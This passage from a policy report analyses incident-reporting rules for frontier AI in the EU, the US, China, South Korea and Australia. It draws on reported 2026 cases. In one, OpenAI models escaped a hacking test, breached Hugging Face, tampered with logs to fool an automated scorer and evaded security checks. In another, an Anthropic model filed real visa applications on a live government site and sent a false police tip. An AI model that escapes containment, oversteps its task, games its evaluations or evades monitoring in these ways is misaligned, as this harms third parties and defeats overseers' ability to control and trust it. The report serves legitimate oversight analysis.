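The EU definition also leaves out most near misses. If a model deceived its developer and switched off its own monitoring without harming anyone, California might require a report under its fourth category, but the EU probably would not.

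### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives exact time limits. These run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
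| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if a company suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even if it hasn't proved it. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The US state laws allow, but don't require, developers to amend their reports.

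A report under the Code is also much fuller than the short description California requires. It covers the chain of events, the people affected, the company's response and an analysis of the cause, including any safeguards that failed. It also includes any related patterns the company's monitoring has detected, such as earlier near misses. An official could therefore learn whether the company had received warnings, but only after a serious incident.

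Under the Code's five-day category, a signatory would probably report the hypothetical theft of March 2027 that month, whereas the US state laws required nothing until a patient died in June. But the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue, perhaps successfully, that copying weights is not by itself serious harm to property.

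Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, while those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. It must still report, but it has to defend its own view of what counts as undue delay.

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports, with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to a Commission statement reported in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This falls short of a safe harbour, because nothing in the Act's article on fines stops the Commission from relying on the facts in the report. The Act requires officials to keep the information confidential,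 including trade secrets.

### The separate rules for high-risk systems

Companies can easily confuse this duty with Article 73 of the same Act, which uses the same definition of a serious incident. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Providers of these systems must report to national authorities within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

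In September 2025 the European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 and a template for high-risk systems. The draft does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Its examples therefore may not apply to a frontier developer's reports, although they could indicate how officials read the shared definition.

An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. The rules will now apply to most listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka. The postponement doesn't affect frontier developers' duty under Article 55, which already applies.

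### Questions that a provider must answer

Article 91 lets the European Commission formally request information from a company to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write, according to the Commission's text of the article.

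A scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can ask the AI Office to use this power to put their questions to a provider.

The link to compliance limits what officials can ask. They can clearly ask how a company tests its models for hacking skill, because Article 55 requires providers to test their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They would have a weaker case for demanding a list of every flaw that Mythos had found in other companies' software. The list would help Europe's defenders but would provide little evidence of whether Anthropic complies with the Act.

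The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete answer to its questions. Suppose it asks how often a developer's models have left their test environment in the past year. The company's logs record 40 cases, but its lawyers report only the two in which the model reached another organisation. If the company has $20 billion in annual turnover, it could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. California's maximum for the same company is $1 million per violation.

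The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response before imposing a fine. The Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made under a code of practice, which gives developers another reason to sign one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the procedure. A company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can request more time for any deadline the Commission sets, if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, so a developer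 can't expect to avoid a fine by prolonging the correspondence.

If written answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under the implementing regulation, it can also demand access to the model weights and the computers that host the model, along with every level of access that the company's own staff have.

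Commission officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they do with the model. This protects their tests, much as secrecy protects the US benchmark. The US tests are voluntary, but a provider that refuses the Commission access risks the same fine as one that gives a false answer.

In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

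### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office started with informal contact and then made formal requests. On July 31, two days before the office's powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent hacking incidents, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach.

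The first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", followed on August 24. That title could mislead a company's lawyers, because under EU competition law a company can be fined only for answering a "simple request" falsely, not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception for requests under Article 91. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

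Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

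The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in talks with the Commission, so they may not have been among the August recipients.

By October both companies had received requests. They had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On October 9 the news agency dpa-AFX also reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the attacks (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

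That day Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Five days later in Dublin, Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These questions relate much more closely to the danger that alarmed governments in April than any of ONCD's known questions do.

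In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises the news outlet Rapporteur's account of these questions, but doesn't specify whether they were a new formal request under Article 91.

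The Commission's question about the number of incidents is nearly the same as one Representative Casar asked the same companies in August, when he did not get a count. If the Commission asked formally, the companies now have a financial reason to answer. However, the Commission has not published its questions or the replies, while anyone can read Casar's letters and check the answers. A compelled request may therefore give officials better information but leave the public with less.

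In an open letter, civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as computing power and test results. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

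The AI Office needs staff to check companies' answers. Virkkunen has said that about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is far more than the few policy staff at ONCD, but the team has to examine replies from more than 30 companies, some with thousands of engineers. The office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on the models. Tips from employees could help officials identify doubtful answers. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

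### Models that nobody has released

The Act may not cover a model still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment.

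Those who think the EU AI Act covers models kept in-house can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the Act ignored everything before release. But it could refer only to the development of models that the company later sells, in which case the Act would not cover a model kept in-house permanently.

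The exemption for unreleased models limits the reporting duty more than it limits information requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so the Commission can ask how they run and monitor those models, and the answers will often describe the systems they use for unreleased models too. The reporting duty depends more directly on which model caused the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

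### When general cybersecurity laws apply

Two other EU laws require cybersecurity reports whether or not AI was involved. The NIS2 Directive, which each member state puts into its own law, covers organisations in listed sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing. Google and Microsoft are covered because they sell cloud computing. The list doesn't include training AI models, so a developer that does only that might not be covered.

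An organisation under NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month later. An incident is significant if it caused, or was capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss, so some near misses count. The organisation whose services are affected must make the report. If attackers used a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might have to report the attack even if the developer didn't know its model had been used.

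Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software products to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident. Makers use one online form to report to the national response teams concerned and ENISA, although a team can delay passing on the details in exceptional circumstances.

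A frontier developer would have to report if, for example, attackers exploited a flaw in the coding tool that its customers install. If its model finds a flaw in another company's web browser, only the browser's maker would have to report it, and only after attackers exploit it. Even if the rule had already applied, nobody would have had to report most of the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced in April.

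### China, South Korea and Australia

China has the shortest deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. They give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report an incident and most other network operators four hours. Operators must report incidents rated "relatively major" or worse, which include those with direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The measures are not specific to AI, but they apply to developers that run an online service in China, because those developers are network operators.

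China also requires reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had two days after learning of a vulnerability in their products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the earlier example of the file-compression library, a Chinese company that sold a product containing the library would have to report the flaw. The government would then know about an unpatched flaw that it could help to fix or use itself.

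South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria must assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These requirements are closer to California's summaries of internal risk than to an incident-reporting law, and the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company if it suspects a violation, powers that Japan's duty to cooperate does not provide. But the maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct a violation is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

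Australia's proposal of September 2026 on "rogue AI" incidents was only a proposal, so it did not yet oblige developers to report anything.

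## Can the US federal government compel developers to report?

The federal government has several powers it could use to make AI developers answer questions, and in 2024 it used one of them to demand reports on the largest models. But no federal law clearly requires a company to report that a model has escaped from a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, November 30, 2026). The administration said on October 9 that incident notification was "not optional", but it didn't cite a law that requires it.

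### The reports that President Biden required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training or planning to train the most powerful models. The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

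A developer had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The order listed finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits among the subjects of those tests. If the order had still been in force in April 2026, and if Mythos Preview's training passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to tell the Commerce Department how well the model could write exploits. ONCD's known questions that month did not cover this ability.

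The legal authority came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though prison might worry its executives. The Commerce Department regularly uses this power to survey industries that supply the military, and it reasoned that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models too. Critics thought this stretched a law about military supplies too far. No court settled the dispute while the order was in force.

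In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter whether they had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the department, which expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, though most of that law expires unless Congress renews it.

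The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers to report, especially on their safety tests, and the department ran a pilot survey that year. The department does not appear to have published the companies' names or any of their answers. The episode shows that a federal agency could set up compulsory reporting within months, but no public evidence shows whether officials learned anything useful from it.

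### Twenty visa applications

In 2026 Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

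Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, on October 9. In another incident, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The Force responded on October 9 with a statement to Axios that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process was "not optional". Until then, the administration's approach had been "voluntary at least in name", according to Curi and colleagues. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) had reported that the White House's testing framework included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

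The Force knew about the visa applications because Anthropic had volunteered the information. It still described the use of government systems as "fraudulent" and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. The company published a report that evening that confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. It is hard to judge whether the report was transparent enough, because the Force had not said what a disclosure should contain.

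### Is "not optional" a legal duty?

A binding reporting rule normally specifies basic details such as who has to report, by when and to whom. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect, specified most of these details, while the Force's statement specified almost none.

| | Commerce Department's proposed rule, 2024 | Super Intelligence Force's statement, October 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
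| Legal authority | Defense Production Act | No law cited; mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the labs |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, done or planned within six months | "Incidents involving their models" |
| Deadline | Every quarter, then 30 days to answer questions | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | The department's Bureau of Industry and Security | No office named |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Failures "will not be tolerated" |
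| Appeal | The company could contest the demand in court | None described |

The lack of legal authority is the most serious problem. A president can order private companies to act only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives him that power. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. An agency that wants to create a new duty under an existing law must also normally publish a draft rule and take comments. The Force did neither before it gave its statement to Axios.

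The statement did call notification "a critical national security obligation" and tell companies to "honor their obligations". It linked these obligations to the memorandum of understanding, apparently meaning the Accord that six companies had signed in September. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, described the Accord as "nonbinding" in December. Even if a court treated the Accord as a contract, it could hardly bind companies that never signed it.

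The trigger would also be hard to apply. Read literally, "incidents involving their models" could mean anything from stolen weights to a chatbot's bad medical advice. Many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The government would need a large staff to sort through the reports if every escape counted, and companies would have to guess which ones to report if only some did.

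The word "immediately" is similarly difficult to apply, because a company may not notice an incident for months. The false tip reached Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. A rule would have to require better monitoring to speed up detection.

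Companies also need to know where to send reports. Fischer and Presta report that when one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. A US developer reading the October 9 statement would not have known whether to contact the Force, the FBI, CISA or the agency whose website its model had used.

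Still, developers have practical reasons to comply. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms, and the administration had already shown it could hurt one of them. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic that limited access to two of the company's models to US citizens, which would have shut out even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). That order concerned access to models, not reporting, but a developer that remembers it will think carefully before ignoring the Force. This kind of pressure may well produce reports, but it gives companies no way to know when they have done enough, and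 it depends on how much each company fears the administration.

### The reporting system and the October guidance

The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day window, ending around February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

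Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the Force's leaders, got the job of building a reporting system that, Stan reports, should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael would therefore have to rely on cooperation or an agency's existing powers.

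If Michael designs a standard form for most of the industry, he will probably also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. ONCD seems to have gone without that clearance in April. The Act bars penalties for ignoring an uncleared form, so the government could find it hard to punish a developer for leaving one blank.

On October 16, one day after the meeting, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published guidance that fills some of the gaps in the Force's statement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, all voluntary. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

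The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act by itself) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The visa applications would probably qualify, because nobody told the model to use the live website and it strayed from its task. Whether 20 incomplete applications were "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the agencies left severity scoring for future work.

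An event can count as a control incident even if no outsider is harmed. An agent that switched off its own monitoring and did nothing else could count, whereas the state laws would require deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. According to Hoefer, companies can share information about control incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

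The definition leaves out attacks in which a person misuses a model. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies consider the action instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. Michael's system is supposed to include hacks and jailbreaks, so it would need a wider definition. Neither seems designed for the concern Mythos prompted in April, because no incident has occurred when a model finds a thousand flaws at its developer's request.

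Even the agencies' descriptions of a control incident differ. Under the guidance, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". But in a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that read only the press release could reasonably conclude that it did not need to report an escape stopped inside its own network. This difference does little damage in voluntary guidance, but it could decide a case under a rule with penalties.

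The guidance may do more to improve reporting through its advice on detection. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing. The agencies advise against relying on AI systems alone and want companies to preserve evidence and keep logs that an agent can't alter. Anthropic did not find the May visa application until late September, so a reporting deadline would not have helped before then.

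The NSA said the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but the guidance is voluntary and cannot require them to. The Force does not appear to have published a form, a definition or a deadline for Michael's system by early December, and the Accord's December 3 timetable has no date for the system.

### Powers that could compel an answer

Representative Casar asked in August how often a developer's models had left their test environment in the past year, but didn't get a count. A congressional committee could subpoena that figure, and the executive branch also has ways to get it.

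The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have the most convenient power to compel reports. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's four leaders, and the only one who runs an agency with such a broad power to question companies.

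Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to demand annual reports as well as one-off answers, so an FTC order could come quite close to a standing duty to report. Such an order would have drawbacks as a source of urgent warnings. The staff report on the 2024 orders took almost a year to appear. The penalty for not answering is only a few hundred dollars a day, so the commission would have to go to court to put real pressure on a large developer. The commission might also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act to send the same questions to most frontier developers.

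The FTC could also try to hold companies to their promises. It has long treated a company's broken promise to its customers as a deceptive practice. If a developer publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one, the commission could argue that the developer had misled its customers. This might give some of the voluntary commitments legal force, but only those that are clear public promises.

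The Commerce Department could also repeat its 2024 survey under the Defense Production Act, adding questions about escapes to the old ones about hacking skill. The Act generally protects confidential answers. Critics would presumably object again that the law is about military supplies, though that objection is weaker now that the Pentagon uses these models and the NSA tests them. The administration would also have to explain why it was bringing back a Biden policy that Trump had revoked.

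Criminal investigators have stronger tools, but can use them only in particular cases. A grand jury can subpoena a developer's logs without proof that anyone committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta think that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. A prosecutor could still investigate whether an employee knew what the model was doing. But secrecy rules restrict how prosecutors can use grand jury evidence, so the experts at CAISI might never see it.

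Export control law also lets the Commerce Department demand records from companies the law covers. This power would suit questions about foreign access to a model better than questions about a failed test in California.

Another criminal law already applies to voluntary answers. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not the agency had the power to ask. Companies could legally ignore ONCD's April questions, but staff who answered could be prosecuted for lying. The same would be true of reports to Michael's system. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer no answer to a detailed one that could turn out to be wrong.

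### Reporting rules that cover some cyber incidents

In 2022, Congress passed CIRCIA, a general reporting law for critical infrastructure, but it still isn't in force. CISA proposed the necessary rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Many commenters asked for the proposal's scope to be narrower. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

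Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA will also be able to question an organisation it suspects of not reporting, and subpoena it if it gets no adequate answer. Depending on the final text, the rule could cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector.

The duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. A developer would probably have to report hackers who broke into its network and copied a model, even if nobody had been hurt. But if the developer's own model broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report. The hospital might see only a login from an unfamiliar address, while the developer might have a complete record of what its model did and no duty to share it with CISA.

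CISA's revised reporting form has the same emphasis. Since November 9 it has included questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it uses a standard catalogue of attackers' methods to describe the activity. These details could help CISA connect several break-ins by the same agent. The agency has not said whether it will use the form under the new rule.

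Government contractors have other reporting duties. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain military information. According to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), a forthcoming rule would set the same deadline for contractors across the government when a breach involves sensitive but unclassified data. A frontier developer that handles such data for a federal agency might have to report the theft of that data, but the rule would not cover a model's escape from a test if the data was never touched.

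Contracts might be the government's quickest way to create a broader reporting duty. An agency that buys access to a model could make incident reports a condition of the sale, with an exact definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it. A developer that refused would lose the sale. Michael is well placed to try this because he works at the Pentagon, one of the largest possible customers. The contract terms would not bind developers that don't sell to the government.

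Developers listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. These rules apply to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and since November 19 to Anthropic, whose share sale the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

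In the hypothetical theft of model weights in March 2027, the securities rule could require disclosure earlier than the state laws, which don't require a report until June. If the developer is publicly traded, the loss of its most valuable product would almost certainly be material, and it would have to announce the theft that month. The announcement would have to cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but not what the stolen model could do to other people's computers, which is what hospitals and banks would most need to know.

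Anthropic would not have had to file a securities report about the visa applications even if it had been publicly listed at the time. The rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems or data, and the affected website belonged to the State Department. Twenty incomplete forms would also be unlikely to matter to investors. A run of such incidents could still become material, for example if it led to lawsuits or made customers leave, and the company might then have to discuss it in its regular filings.

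### Bills before Congress

A new law would be the most straightforward way to require notification, since Congress can supply the authority, definition and penalty that the Force's statement lacks. None of the proposals had become law by early December. Opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on September 29, the same day six companies signed the Accord.

The House's FRONTIER Act would set a lower reporting threshold than the states do and let the government act on the information it receives. CFO Dive reports that the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict the development or use of an advanced model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said after Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins that the country can't run AI safety "on the honor system".

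The power to suspend a model would make reports more useful, but it could also make developers more reluctant to volunteer them. A company that reports a near miss under an ordinary reporting law might get an unwelcome letter, while under the FRONTIER Act it might worry about losing the right to sell its main product. The high standard for a suspension should reassure developers about most incidents, such as twenty stray visa applications, which fall far short of catastrophe.

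Another bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI, CyberScoop reported. Investigators could look into details that a company's own report left out and compare cases across developers. They would still depend on someone to tell them that a hack had happened and that an AI model was responsible.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), model evaluators would not need a licence, unlike assessors under the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect developers from hasty or politically motivated orders, and the government had recently restricted Anthropic's models suddenly. But going to court would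 slow the government's response in an emergency, and officials would need good evidence, much of which the developer would hold.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The wording matters because a federal law that displaced the states' reporting duties without imposing an equally strict one could leave the government with fewer reports than it gets now.

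## Which rules covered the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach?

EU law was probably the only law that required OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, though legal experts disagree about whether it did. California officials said the breach fell below their threshold. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and no US federal law clearly applied. Most of what outsiders know comes from reports that the two companies and two invited research groups chose to publish.

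### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the models to a closed test environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service, and they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

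Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. They appear in Axios' account and in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
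| July 8 to 13 | The main attack takes place, peaking from July 11 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach and blames an AI agent of unknown origin |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the two research groups publish their reports |

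Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If CIRCIA had been in force and had covered Hugging Face, officials would probably have received a similar report that described the damage but didn't name OpenAI.

### Why California did not require a report

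Nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena divided that definition into three conditions and found reasons to doubt whether each was met.

The first condition is that the model used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody had said publicly whether the models had tried to hide what they did. Evidence from August makes this condition much easier to meet. The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions, mainly to convince the test's automated scorer that they had solved its problems properly. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakery, all on a small scale. The agents had also evaded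 automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That would weaken the argument OpenAI's lawyers could make that fooling a scorer is different from defeating a company's security.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this condition is probably met too. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena point out that nothing suggests it was designed to bring out an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

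The last condition, that the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial losses and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties, and that most improvements in AI make the possible consequences somewhat worse. But the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fell short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk only in scale. A developer could defend a decision not to report the breach, though a cautious one would have reported it anyway.

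Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies the condition that the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside groups published their reports, so he may not have known about the tampering.

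Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little from the report. It would have been due by August 4, 15 days after OpenAI discovered its role, and would have needed only a short description of the event. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 already contained about as much information. A report on the late-May escape would have been more useful, but the escape had harmed nobody and there was no sign yet of deception.

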